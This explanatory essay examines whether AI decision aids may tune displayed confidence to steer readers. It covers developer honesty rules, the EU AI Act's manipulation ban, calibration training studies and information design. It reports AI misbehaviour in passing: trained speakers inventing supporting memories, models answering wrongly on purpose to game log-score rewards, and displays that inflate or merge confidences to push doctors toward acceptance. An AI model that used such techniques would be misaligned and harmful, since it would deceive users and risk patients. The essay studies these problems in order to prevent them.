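Telling people the aid's overall accuracy wouldn't be enough either. Vodrahalli and colleagues told the people whose responses they modelled that the advice was about 80% accurate, but people can't work out from that average what a particular displayed number means.

If disclosure succeeds, it may also remove the benefit. Alan Strudler, whom Noggle quotes, holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. This suggests repeating the trial with doctors who have the table and understand it. The benefit depended on a false belief if it disappears, but not if the altered number still improves their decisions, perhaps by prompting them to take a second look.

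This reply helps fixed mappings much more than learned policies. A hospital can print a whole fixed mapping on one page. With a learned policy, it could tell doctors that a network chooses each message to help them decide well, but they still couldn't work back from the message to the estimate, so they would need to see both.

### What AI developers' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The current version, from January 2026, replaced a list of principles from 2023 (Fortune, 2026). It states that Claude should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", and it makes no exception for users who would decide better with an exaggerated number.

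Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. It also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements. Claude would break this rule if it used "Advice strength 86" knowing that the reader would take it for a probability. But Claude may answer within a framework that is clear from context. For example, it can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, partly because the user can still ask what it thinks of tarot. By analogy, a redefined scale seems acceptable if the doctor understands it and can ask for the plain estimate.

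The constitution's honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, including any confidence it states. If Claude reported 70% and a fixed table in the hospital's software changed it to 86% before the doctor saw it, Claude would have been honest but the doctor would still be misled. Anthropic also forbids businesses from instructing Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, but the hospital wouldn't need to instruct Claude, because its software would make the change afterwards.

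OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". An early version listed "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours, which it separated from its firmer rules and presented as a template for handling conflicts between goals. Read literally, the second would rule out tuning a stated confidence for its effect on the reader, though only as a default.

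### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to whole AI systems, so it could cover a hospital's display however the software produces the number. It prohibits selling or using a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under two conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

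The European Commission explained how it reads the article in guidelines from February 2025, which *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) notes are non-binding. Although the article uses the word "purposefully", the Commission doesn't require any human to have intended the manipulation. It gives the example of a system that learns deceptive techniques because they improve its performance at its task. The developers of a learned policy therefore can't escape the ban by showing that they never meant it to deceive. The Commission does exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the EU settled the final text, also sought to separate systematic manipulation from accidents, and proposed interpreting "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness.

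The conditions might apply to the doctor who accepts any diagnosis displayed at 75% or more. The altered number leads her to skip reading the scan, a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Raising the displayed confidence from 70% to 86% without disclosing the change plausibly fits that description.

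Renaming the scale might not take the display outside the article. The Commission treats visible labels on chatbots and faked media as reducing the risk of deception, but says the ban also covers techniques people can't resist even when they know about them. For guidance, it also looks to EU consumer law, where judges have held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way.

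The requirement of significant harm limits the ban far more than questions about intent do. Vodrahalli and colleagues' painting task would not meet it, because assigning a painting to the wrong period does little harm, and the Act also exempts research on systems before they reach the market. If a system misleads a doctor, harm to the patient counts. The Commission says there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, and that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

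An altered display that misleads doctors falls outside Article 5(1)(a) if it neither causes significant harm nor is reasonably likely to, whether a committee or a network chose the number. A display that prevents five serious mistakes but causes three is harder to classify. The article refers to significant harm to a person or group, and it is unclear from the wording whether the five patients who benefited would count in the hospital's favour.

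## The case that the reward matters more than whether the display is learned

At the second hospital, a network trained on simulated doctors displayed 86% for a diagnosis with a 70% chance of being right. If its developers rewarded it whenever a simulated doctor accepted a diagnosis, the inflated number is expected. But they could have rewarded it for leaving the doctor with an accurate belief about the patient. Under that reward, showing 86% to doctors who believe the displayed number would be an error, and more training should remove it.

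The best defence of learned displays is that the reward matters more than whether the display is learned. Belief management is worrying because whoever manages a belief may benefit from its being false. Rewarding the display with a strictly proper score on the reader's belief removes that conflict, because the true probability scores best on average. Training a display on people's responses then resembles a good teacher rewording an explanation that her class has misunderstood. She chooses her words for their effect on what the pupils believe, and few people would call that manipulation.

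### What three rewards favour

Suppose an aid recommends one of two answers, the recommendation has a 60% chance of being right, and the reader knows nothing else about the question. Let b be her belief that the recommendation is right after she sees the display.

If the reward is the log score of her belief, its average is:

0.6 × ln(b) + 0.4 × ln(1 − b)

The slope of this expression is 0.6/b − 0.4/(1 − b). It is positive when b is below 60%, zero at 60% and negative above 60%, so the best belief is 60%.

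If the reward is team accuracy, it depends only on which answer she picks. She takes the recommendation whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be correct, and she is then right 60% of the time, so the reward is the same whether she is barely persuaded or certain.

If the reward is for acceptance, and she accepts the recommendation with a probability equal to her belief, b, the average reward is also b, which is highest when her belief is 100%. The true probability doesn't affect this average, so the reward would favour certainty just as much if the recommendation had a 5% chance of being right.

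| Reader's belief | Average log score | Team accuracy | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | −0.69 | 60% | 51% |
| 60% | −0.67 | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | −0.78 | 60% | 80% |
| 99% | −1.85 | 60% | 99% |

In the table, team accuracy is the same whether the reader believes 60% or is certain, but only because she always acts on her belief. Suppose instead that she hesitates, and follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her belief, b. She is then right 0.6b + 0.4(1 − b) of the time, which is 52% when she believes 60% and 60% when she is certain. Rewarding team accuracy then also favours making her certain of a recommendation that is wrong four times in ten. Real people do hesitate, as many did in the data of Vodrahalli and colleagues.

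Rewarding decisions isn't always a bad idea, though. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, build on a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when one's confidence is above t. With t at 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. With any single value of t, as with team accuracy, the reward is the same for any two confidences that lead to the same decision. But if the reward is summed over every value of t, an overstated confidence leads to answers at some thresholds where declining was better. Tan and colleagues show that the sum is then a strictly proper score, provided every threshold gets some weight.

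Weights of 2(1 − t), for instance, give the reward based on the Brier score from the first section. So a reward for good decisions can protect the reader's belief if it covers enough different decisions. A doctor might use one displayed probability to decide both whether to order a blood test and whether to start an antibiotic. The two decisions have different thresholds, so an exaggerated probability that is harmless for one may be harmful for the other.

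### Linguistic calibration

In 2024, Band and colleagues developed a reward for whole paragraphs of text, based on the reader's belief. A person asks a language model for a paragraph and later faces a question that the paragraph bears on. A doctor might read a generated note about a patient and then have to diagnose the patient. She assigns probabilities to the possible answers, perhaps 80% to one condition and 20% to another. The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if her forecasts are calibrated.

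Calibration in this sense depends on the reader as well as the model, so the same paragraph could leave one reader well informed and mislead another.

Band and colleagues wanted to reward the quality of people's decisions, but tracing a real decision back to a paragraph is hard, so they scored forecasts instead. They proved that a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly predict how well her decisions will turn out on average. The scope of this guarantee depends on which of several definitions of calibration her forecasts meet.

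Training had two stages, both using questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia collection. A language model first turned each question into a request for a paragraph. For example, "In which classic book does a boy hide in a ship's apple barrel?" would become a request to write about that book.

The first stage, summary distillation, gave the model some ability to state confidence. Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2 then merged the eight into one, with confidences that reflected how often each claim had appeared. If six of the eight named *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might put that answer at about 75%. Band and colleagues trained Llama to imitate these merged paragraphs. The confidences come from how consistent the model is with itself, so no reader is involved at this stage.

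The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model wrote a paragraph, a reader used it to forecast the answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the correct answer. Having people read every paragraph would have cost too much, so Band and colleagues used a surrogate reader, two networks trained to copy Claude's forecasts. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

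This design had a loophole because the second network judged each answer separately. Its probabilities could add up to more than 100%, so a paragraph that made five rival answers all look certain could have earned full marks if any of them was right. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty whenever the total was not 100%, and they prove that a large enough penalty keeps the score strictly proper. They also added a constant to every reward. In theory this doesn't change which forecast is best, but they found that it reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

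A surrogate reader also has blind spots, and a model that trains against it for long enough may find them. It might hit on a phrase that the surrogate reads as 90% and people read as 60%. To make this less likely, Band and colleagues charged the model for drifting away from its first-stage version. From the reward for each paragraph, they subtracted:

0.1 × ln(paragraph's probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the first-stage model)

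Averaged over the current model's paragraphs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the current model is 100 times as likely to write some paragraph as the first-stage model was, the penalty is 0.46, so an odd phrase is worth using only if it raises the surrogate reward a lot. As a further check, Band and colleagues took the five versions of the model with the highest surrogate rewards and kept the one that gave the best calibration with Claude as the reader.

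They then gave paragraphs on 1,008 trivia questions to human readers:

| Model | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Readers' calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be factually correct | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is. The factual model's answers express no doubt, so readers treated nearly all of them as certain, and its calibration error is just its error rate. Most of the improvement came from stating any sensible confidence. With human readers, the reward on the reader's belief accounts for the fall in error from 0.163 to 0.116, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two figures overlap slightly. With Claude reading paragraphs on more than 11,000 questions, the error fell from 0.166 to 0.108, and the intervals were well apart.

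Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material. On biomedical questions, with Claude as the reader, the calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the factual model. On short biographies, which the model had not practised, it was 0.266 compared with 0.601. A doctor who relied on these confidences would often badly misjudge how likely an answer was to be right, even though the reward was strictly proper. Such a reward makes it best for the model to convey its true chance of being right, but the model still has to estimate that chance.

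### LACIE and the confident tone

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues based the reward on a listener's decision instead of a forecast. Their method, LACIE, is a game between two language models, a speaker and a listener. The speaker answers a trivia question in a sentence or two, in a way meant to convey its confidence. The listener receives the response with the answer blanked out and gives a probability of accepting it. It is instructed to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept any answer that sounds confident.

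They counted a response as accepted if this probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data. They ranked accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers joint first, followed by rejected right answers and then accepted wrong answers. They built 13,785 pairs from ten responses to each of 10,000 questions, with one response in each pair ranked above the other, and trained the speaker to favour the higher-ranked response.

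This ranking is much safer than a reward for acceptance, since it puts a persuasive wrong answer at the bottom. But it isn't a proper score on belief. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues later gave human listeners a points system based on it, with 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, accepting it earns 0.2 points on average and rejecting it earns 0.1, so the listener should accept. She earns the same for accepting whether she thinks the answer is 60% or 100% likely to be right.

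Five people took part in the human test, which excluded questions they already knew. The speaker was Mistral-7B, another small model from that period:

| Result | Before LACIE (79 answers) | After LACIE (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The speaker was right 37 times in both columns, so the improvement came from people being better able to tell when to believe it, not from the speaker knowing more. With five people and fewer than 80 answers per column, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction favors learned displays.

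Some of the improvement may have come from admissions of ignorance. In the larger test with a simulated listener, the trained speaker gave no answer to about 25% of the questions, compared with under 1% before training. It chose these questions fairly well, since the untrained model was right on only 33% of them, compared with 62% of the rest.

The trained speaker also used a more authoritative tone. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might find this annoying. But if the speaker sounds like that mostly when it is right, the tone is evidence that its answer is correct.

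The speaker's added detail is more troubling, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that language models often support their answers with invented material, such as a memory of seeing a film at the cinema. Their ranking checks only whether the final answer is right, so a made-up memory that gets a right answer accepted ranks as high as a true explanation. However, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, automated judges rated 55% of the trained speaker's answers as truthful, up from 27% before training, though they rated slightly fewer as informative.

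### Training without a human model

Much of the work since 2024 drops the simulated reader and scores the model's own stated confidence against whether its answer was right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a question, answer it, reason about its uncertainty, and then state a confidence q. They again used the reward based on the Brier score.

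An honest report earns 0.36 on average for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and 0.64 for one that is 80% likely, so the model also gains by finding better answers.

The log score doesn't work here. If an answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln(q) when right and ln(1 − q) when wrong, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They report that it can occur on practical datasets under rewards that permit it, and that rewards designed to rule it out are resistant to it.

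Band and colleagues also used a log score, but theirs doesn't have this problem because it depends on the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. A deliberately wrong paragraph would leave that probability low and score very badly. In this respect, scoring the reader's belief about the world is safer than scoring the model's confidence in itself.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 63.0% and the calibration error was 0.37. With a confidence score added to the reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On six other datasets, the model trained with the confidence score had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the reward for correctness and 0.40 before any training. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model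 sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error on the original questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement on those questions came from the change in reward.

Later methods mostly change what the reward is applied to:

- *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a proper score to the probabilities that a model gives to a set of possible confidence statements, so that a model with a 66.7% chance of being right should state 67%.
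- *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) moves from a single best answer to distributions over several.
- *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning as well as about its answer.

Two other papers from 2026 examine how this kind of training affects a model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* finds that models already have a weak internal signal of how likely they are to be right, and that training mainly improves how they turn it into a stated number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* finds that models tend to state the same few numbers for both right and wrong answers. It proposes reading confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust directly, instead of having the model write a number.

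Tan and colleagues also show that strictly proper rewards can differ in how heavily they penalize different mistakes. When the true chance is 60%, stating either 40% or 80% lowers a model's average reward by 0.04 under the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Under a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which Tan and colleagues also test, stating 40% lowers it by 0.04 and stating 80% lowers it by 0.08. Both rewards are highest on average when the model states 60%, but a model that hasn't learned perfectly will tend to err in the direction with the smaller penalty, and their experiments found biases of this kind. A developer who wanted the aid to sound more confident could therefore pick a proper reward that penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence.

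Training without a human model avoids the objection that training could exploit a weakness in how people read, because it doesn't optimise the message against a simulated reader. An auditor can also check the result by comparing stated confidences with outcomes, without running an experiment on doctors. However, the method can't correct for a doctor who misreads an accurate number.

### When an accurate belief requires a false number

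Under the average values that Li and Steyvers estimated, a doctor who sees 60% believes about 71%. Training the aid to display the model's own confidence, here 60%, would leave her belief at about 71%. A reward on her belief would favour displaying 43%, because she would read that as 60%. But the aid would then be stating that the diagnosis it recommends is probably wrong, when it estimates that the diagnosis is probably right. Anthropic's rule against conveying less confidence than a model has would forbid this, even though it gives the doctor a true belief.

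The fixed mapping of Vodrahalli and colleagues shows that this can happen in practice, in the opposite direction. Their reward was close to the one that Band and colleagues used, but their simulated people often ignored advice that looked unsure, so the best mapping exaggerated the AI's confidence. Band and colleagues trained their surrogate reader on forecasts that mostly matched the stated percentages, so the best way to get a forecast of 60% from it was to state 60%. Similar rewards led a fixed mapping to display false numbers and a learned policy to state roughly accurate ones. This supports the view that being learned isn't what makes a display misleading. But it also means that a proper reward isn't enough to keep a display accurate, because the result depends on how the simulated reader responds.

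Doctors interpret numbers differently, which weakens the possible defence that a displayed number has done its job if it produces the right belief. Suppose half of them read numbers as Li and Steyvers's average person does and half take them literally. The single number with the best average log score is about 55%. The literal readers end up believing 55% and the others 68%, so the displayed number is false and neither group believes the true probability. Showing each group a different number would fix this, but only if the aid can identify which kind of reader each doctor is, which raises other worries.

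The defence is stronger for words than for numbers. "Likely" has no exact value, so the only way to check whether an aid uses it accurately is to find out what readers take it to mean. To score biographies, Band and colleagues used values from an older study of people, in which "likely" meant 75% and "good chance" 65%. If an aid's readers take "likely" to mean 75%, tuning the aid to use it for diagnoses with a 75% chance seems as harmless as writing in a language they understand.

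Readers also disagree about how much confidence a word expresses. Yeh, Dong and Yu (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a phrase such as "probably" as a range of probabilities that different readers might perceive. Their method rewrites a finished answer so that its wording fits a calibrated confidence, and it improved calibration by up to 58%. It accounts for how readers interpret the wording without training the model to influence them.

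### Simulated readers and real ones

A reward on the reader's belief is only as good as the simulation of the reader. The human tests in 2024 were meant to check this simulation, but the participants were not typical readers. Band and colleagues told them to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore anything they already knew. They chose 15 of 117 people by testing how well they did this, and later dropped five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. This was reasonable quality control, but it partly selected for people who read as the simulated reader did.

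Even so, the confidences that these people took from the final model's paragraphs correlated with Claude's at only 0.63. On a small sample that more than one person read, people's confidences correlated with each other at 0.89. People apparently agreed more with each other than with the simulation, perhaps because they share ways of reading that Claude lacks. A policy trained against the simulation for longer could come to depend on those differences.

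The simulated listener in LACIE is a cruder stand-in, because it was instructed to accept whatever sounded confident. This suits someone who has no idea of the answer, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out questions whose answers their human listeners already knew. But a doctor has usually examined the patient, and she combines the aid's message with what she has seen. Neither experiment measured how accurate a user's belief is after combining the two.

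It also matters which beliefs the reward covers. A paragraph that leads a doctor to the right probability of pneumonia might give her a false idea of why the aid suggests pneumonia, or of the extent of its knowledge about lungs. A score based only on the diagnosis would not detect either error. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a broader measure called belief misalignment, which compares a listener's beliefs with the truth across every feature of the situation that matters to her. It penalises even a true statement if it leaves her with a false belief. Developers could use a measure like this to penalise an invented memory that happens to support a right answer, but they would first have to list the beliefs that matter to a doctor and find a way to measure each one.

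## The case for allowing only messages that are true on average

A strictly proper reward can still favour a false number, as with the doctor who has to see 43% to believe 60%. A hospital could instead allow the display to show only calibrated messages. A designer or a learning system could then optimise the display for any goal within that limit.

Because this rule concerns only the messages, it applies equally to a committee's table and a trained network. An auditor can check compliance using only the displayed numbers and the outcomes, without establishing what the committee intended or what the network predicts.

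The rule protects a doctor who takes the displayed numbers at face value. She expects 30 mistakes in every 100 diagnoses displayed at 70%, and she gets about that many. If she later learns how the hospital picks its messages, she has no exaggeration to correct for.

The rule also limits how many cases can be shown with high confidence. Suppose a program flags 100 scans for possible pneumonia and 30 of the patients have it. No calibrated display can show 60% or more on more than half of these scans, because 50 scans at 60% would already account for all 30 patients with pneumonia. This limit holds however powerful the optimiser is. Without the rule, the program could display 99% on every scan.

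The fixed mapping of Vodrahalli and colleagues gives each estimate its own displayed number. If the estimates are calibrated, such a mapping satisfies the rule only if it displays every estimate unchanged. The only change the rule allows is to merge different estimates under one message.

### Information design

Economists call the study of such choices information design. In the usual model, a sender has information that a receiver needs for a decision. Before looking at any case, the sender commits to a rule for turning the information into messages. The rule may assign the same message to different cases but can't misstate them. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and decides.

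A school that reports exam marks only as "pass" or "fail" does something similar. If everyone knows the pass mark is 50, a "pass" is accurate, although it hides the difference between 51 and 95. Moving the pass mark changes both which pupils pass and what an employer should conclude from a pass. If the school could secretly lower the pass mark after reading the papers, employers would overrate its pupils, which is why the model requires a public commitment.

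A person who reasoned perfectly and effortlessly would never gain from merging, since she could ignore any distinction she didn't need. Merging can therefore help only people who make mistakes with exact numbers or find them tiring to use.

### Why a vaguer message can lead to better decisions

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, apply this to people who weigh evidence badly. A loan officer reads an application, forms her own view of whether the applicant will repay on time, and sees a message about an AI's estimate. She and the bank both want to approve the loans that applicants will repay. The theory doesn't assume any particular bias. It mainly requires that a higher estimate never makes her less willing to approve.

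A disagreement region is a set of cases in which the loan officer would decide differently from a perfect reasoner with the same information. Suppose the AI's estimate already accounts for everything in the application, so a perfect reasoner would rely on it alone. The officer instead averages it with her own estimate. If she gives an applicant a 35% chance of repaying and the AI gives 60%, she gets 47.5% and refuses a loan she should approve. If the AI had given 90%, she would have got 62.5% and approved the loan.

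Now suppose the bank shows her only whether the AI's estimate is above 50%, and the estimates above 50% average 75%. She averages 35% with 75%, gets 55%, and approves both applicants. The bank has merged a case she would have got wrong with one she would have got right, and she now decides both correctly.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the bank knew the decision-maker's opinion of each applicant, a two-way split would be the best display. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people interpret the merged message, it would beat the exact estimate for anyone whose beliefs depart from perfect reasoning. But the bank usually doesn't know that opinion, so it has to use the same threshold for everyone.

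Their answer is to put the threshold roughly where someone who knew only the AI's estimate would switch from refusing to approving. If a repaid loan earns g and a default costs c, approving pays when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, so the threshold is:

c / (c + g)

With equal stakes, this is 50%. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, it is 80%.

This threshold is only approximately the best. Raising it from 50% to 55% changes the message from "Yes" to "No" for applicants in between. It also makes every "Yes" stronger evidence and every "No" weaker evidence, so officers may follow the message in different cases than before. This second effect is small if officers are on the verge of switching in only a few cases. The approximation is also better if the cases in which officers follow the message are typical of all cases, because the best threshold for those cases is then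 the best one overall. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, as both conditions come closer to holding exactly, the best threshold converges on c/(c + g).

The proof compares one threshold with another. It doesn't show that a bank unable to see the officer's opinion should prefer any threshold to the exact estimate, so an experiment was needed to test this.

### The trial with loan specialists

In late 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited about 150 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real past applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. After ten practice applications, each specialist judged ten more under each of five displays. One display gave no AI help, one showed the AI's probability of repayment, and three showed only whether that probability was above a threshold. The researchers explained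 the AI, the threshold and the overall rate of repayment to everyone.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The stakes were equal, so the theory prescribed 50% in advance. That display led to decisions 4 percentage points more accurate than those made with the exact probability and 6 points more accurate than those made with no help. The 4-point advantage falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications people saw, but stays statistically significant. People also decided about 7% faster than with the exact probability.

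The best display recovered only about a third of the accuracy that people lost by departing from the exact probabilities. Following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, and approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time.

All three yes-or-no displays were true, yet the best and worst differed by seven points. A designer limited to true messages can still do a good deal of good or harm. The wording may also have contributed to the gap, because "Yes" is easily read as "approve", and that reading gave the right advice only at the 50% threshold.

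### Predicting accuracy from the displayed probability

An experiment on fact-checking led to the opposite advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky base their method on V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. They assume that V depends only on the displayed number, not on its wording or on which estimates the designer merged to produce it. Under that assumption, a researcher who has measured V can predict the accuracy of any calibrated display.

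Merging replaces several points on the curve with a single point at their average. In the fact-checking data, people were right about 73% of the time when they saw 24%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%. If a display showed equal numbers of these statements separately, people would be right on 76% of them. If it merged them, all would appear as 52.5%, where people were right only about 63% of the time, so merging would lower accuracy by 13 percentage points.

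A curve is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. When V is convex, no merger raises accuracy, so no calibrated display yields higher accuracy than the exact estimate. An experiment could not test every possible merger, but this result covers them all.

To measure V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and the estimates came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could search the web. The measured curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

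People improved on the AI most when it was unsure. When they saw 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone could have done no better than chance. When they saw a number below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best plan was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and to show people the exact estimate for the rest. If people had to make every decision, the best plan was to show them every estimate.

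In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested their predictions on 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three averages | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
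| The AI decides confident cases, people see exact estimates for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people see no individual estimates for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

No prediction missed by more than 1.6 points. The first row is an easier test than the others because it repeats the display the researchers used to measure the curve. The largest miss was for people without AI help, who did better than the curve predicted. Statements on which the AI is confident are probably easier for people too, so people's accuracy doesn't depend only on the displayed number.

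The display with three averages sorted the estimates into three bands and showed 24%, 57% or 81%. People did about as well with it as with exact estimates, so a designer could simplify the display here with almost no loss in performance. But simplifying had no detectable benefit, whereas it did in the loan trial.

Agarwal and colleagues then recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly on its own. If people saw its exact estimates and made every decision, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. The best plan would send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% under GPT-4o, and would reach 86.7% accuracy. The recalculation involved no new participants, so it assumes that people respond to displayed estimates as they did in 2024. If they now defer to AI more, they would lose less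 accuracy by overruling it.

### Why the two studies recommend different displays

Given the AI's probability, the loan specialists' own opinions didn't help to predict repayment. They could therefore do no better than approve every applicant the AI put above 50%, and seeing the exact probability mostly gave them more chances to depart from that rule.

The fact-checkers could search for evidence, and an exact estimate showed them which statements were most worth searching. They spent about 40% less time on statements displayed at 100% than on those displayed at 50%. Sorting the statements into only two groups would have hidden which ones needed a search.

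Agarwal and colleagues show how much this matters by changing the goal in their own data. If the designer wants people to agree with the AI rather than be right, the curve is no longer convex, and the best display is a two-way split at about 52%, much like the one that worked for loans. For a hospital, this suggests showing exact estimates to a doctor who has examined the patient, and perhaps showing only whether the estimate is above or below a single threshold to a doctor who sees just the scan the program has already read.

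Dreyfuss and Hoong also dispute the other team's assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the displayed number. They argue that this can't hold when the person and the AI share much of their information. For example, suppose a fact-checker already knows whatever the AI knows. If a designer merges statements that the AI puts at 0% and 100% and displays them all as 50%, the fact-checker will still get every one right. When the AI's estimate really is 50%, she will be right only half the time, even though the displayed number is the same.

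In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (at most 0.2 among statements with the same true answer), which may be why the predictions were so accurate. In the loan trial, people's judgements overlapped much more with the AI's, so a curve measured with exact probabilities might have badly mispredicted the effect of merging.

### Steering with true messages

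Suppose a program estimates a 55% chance that its diagnosis is right for each of 50 scans, and an 85% chance for each of another 50. Its vendor merges the two groups and displays "70%" on all 100 scans. The message is true on average, since about 70 of the diagnoses will be right.

The doctor who uses the program accepts any diagnosis displayed at 65% or more. Under the threshold rule of Bansal and colleagues, this cutoff would suit someone who is right 90% of the time alone, spends half a unit of effort reading a scan, and faces a penalty of 1 for a mistake. She would read the 50 weaker cases herself if she saw the exact estimates, but with the merged display she accepts all 100 diagnoses.

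| Display | Scans she reads | Correct decisions in 100 | Her average score after effort and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 85% shown separately | 50 | 87.5 | 0.50 |
| All shown as 70% | 0 | 70 | 0.40 |

The merger results in 17.5 fewer correct decisions in every 100. A vendor that markets its software as saving time might still prefer the merger, and a policy trained with a reward for acceptance could learn it without anyone suggesting it.

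A defender of the rule could answer that the doctor knows what "70%" covers and accepts the diagnoses anyway. With only the merged number, accepting is her best choice, because reading every scan would give her an average score of 0.30. She has no false belief about the group, but knowing the rule doesn't let her identify which cases she should read and which she could safely accept. The program could have separated them for her.

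Calibration does limit how many weaker cases the vendor can get over the doctor's threshold. If that threshold were 75%, the vendor could merge only 25 of the weaker cases with the 50 stronger ones before the average fell below it. With false numbers, it could get all 50 weaker cases over the threshold.

Dreyfuss and Hoong describe their method as changing the AI's signals "without deception". Their specialists knew the threshold and had a truthful message about each applicant. But the method still steers people as an exaggerated number would. By their own account, merging an estimate of 51% with one of 100% makes the weaker estimate seem stronger, so people follow it more often.

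The loan display helped because its threshold served the specialist's goal, whereas the vendor's merger serves the vendor. A calibration check can't distinguish the two, so someone still has to examine what the designer is optimising for. This is easier when the threshold is public, because a bank's managers could compare it with c/(c + g), using their own figures for defaults and repaid loans, and ask the designer to explain any large difference.

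### What a small tolerance allows

No real display is perfectly calibrated, so a workable rule must tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study how a designer with private aims would use that tolerance. In their model, the user takes the displayed number as accurate and makes the best decision on that basis. The designer may choose any display whose expected calibration error (ECE) stays within a fixed budget.

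They prove that when a designer's payoff depends only on which number appears, the designer's best display overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and reports those in the middle exactly. They treat this display as the result of two steps. The designer first chooses a perfectly calibrated display, merging cases if that helps, and then shifts some of its numbers as far as the budget allows.

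Allowing even a small calibration error can help the vendor. With the same 100 scans and a doctor who accepts diagnoses displayed at 75% confidence, a perfectly calibrated vendor can get her to accept 75 diagnoses. With an ECE of 0.01, it can get her to accept 80, by displaying 75% on a group that is 73.75% correct. Each further 0.01 adds five, and at 0.05 she accepts all 100.

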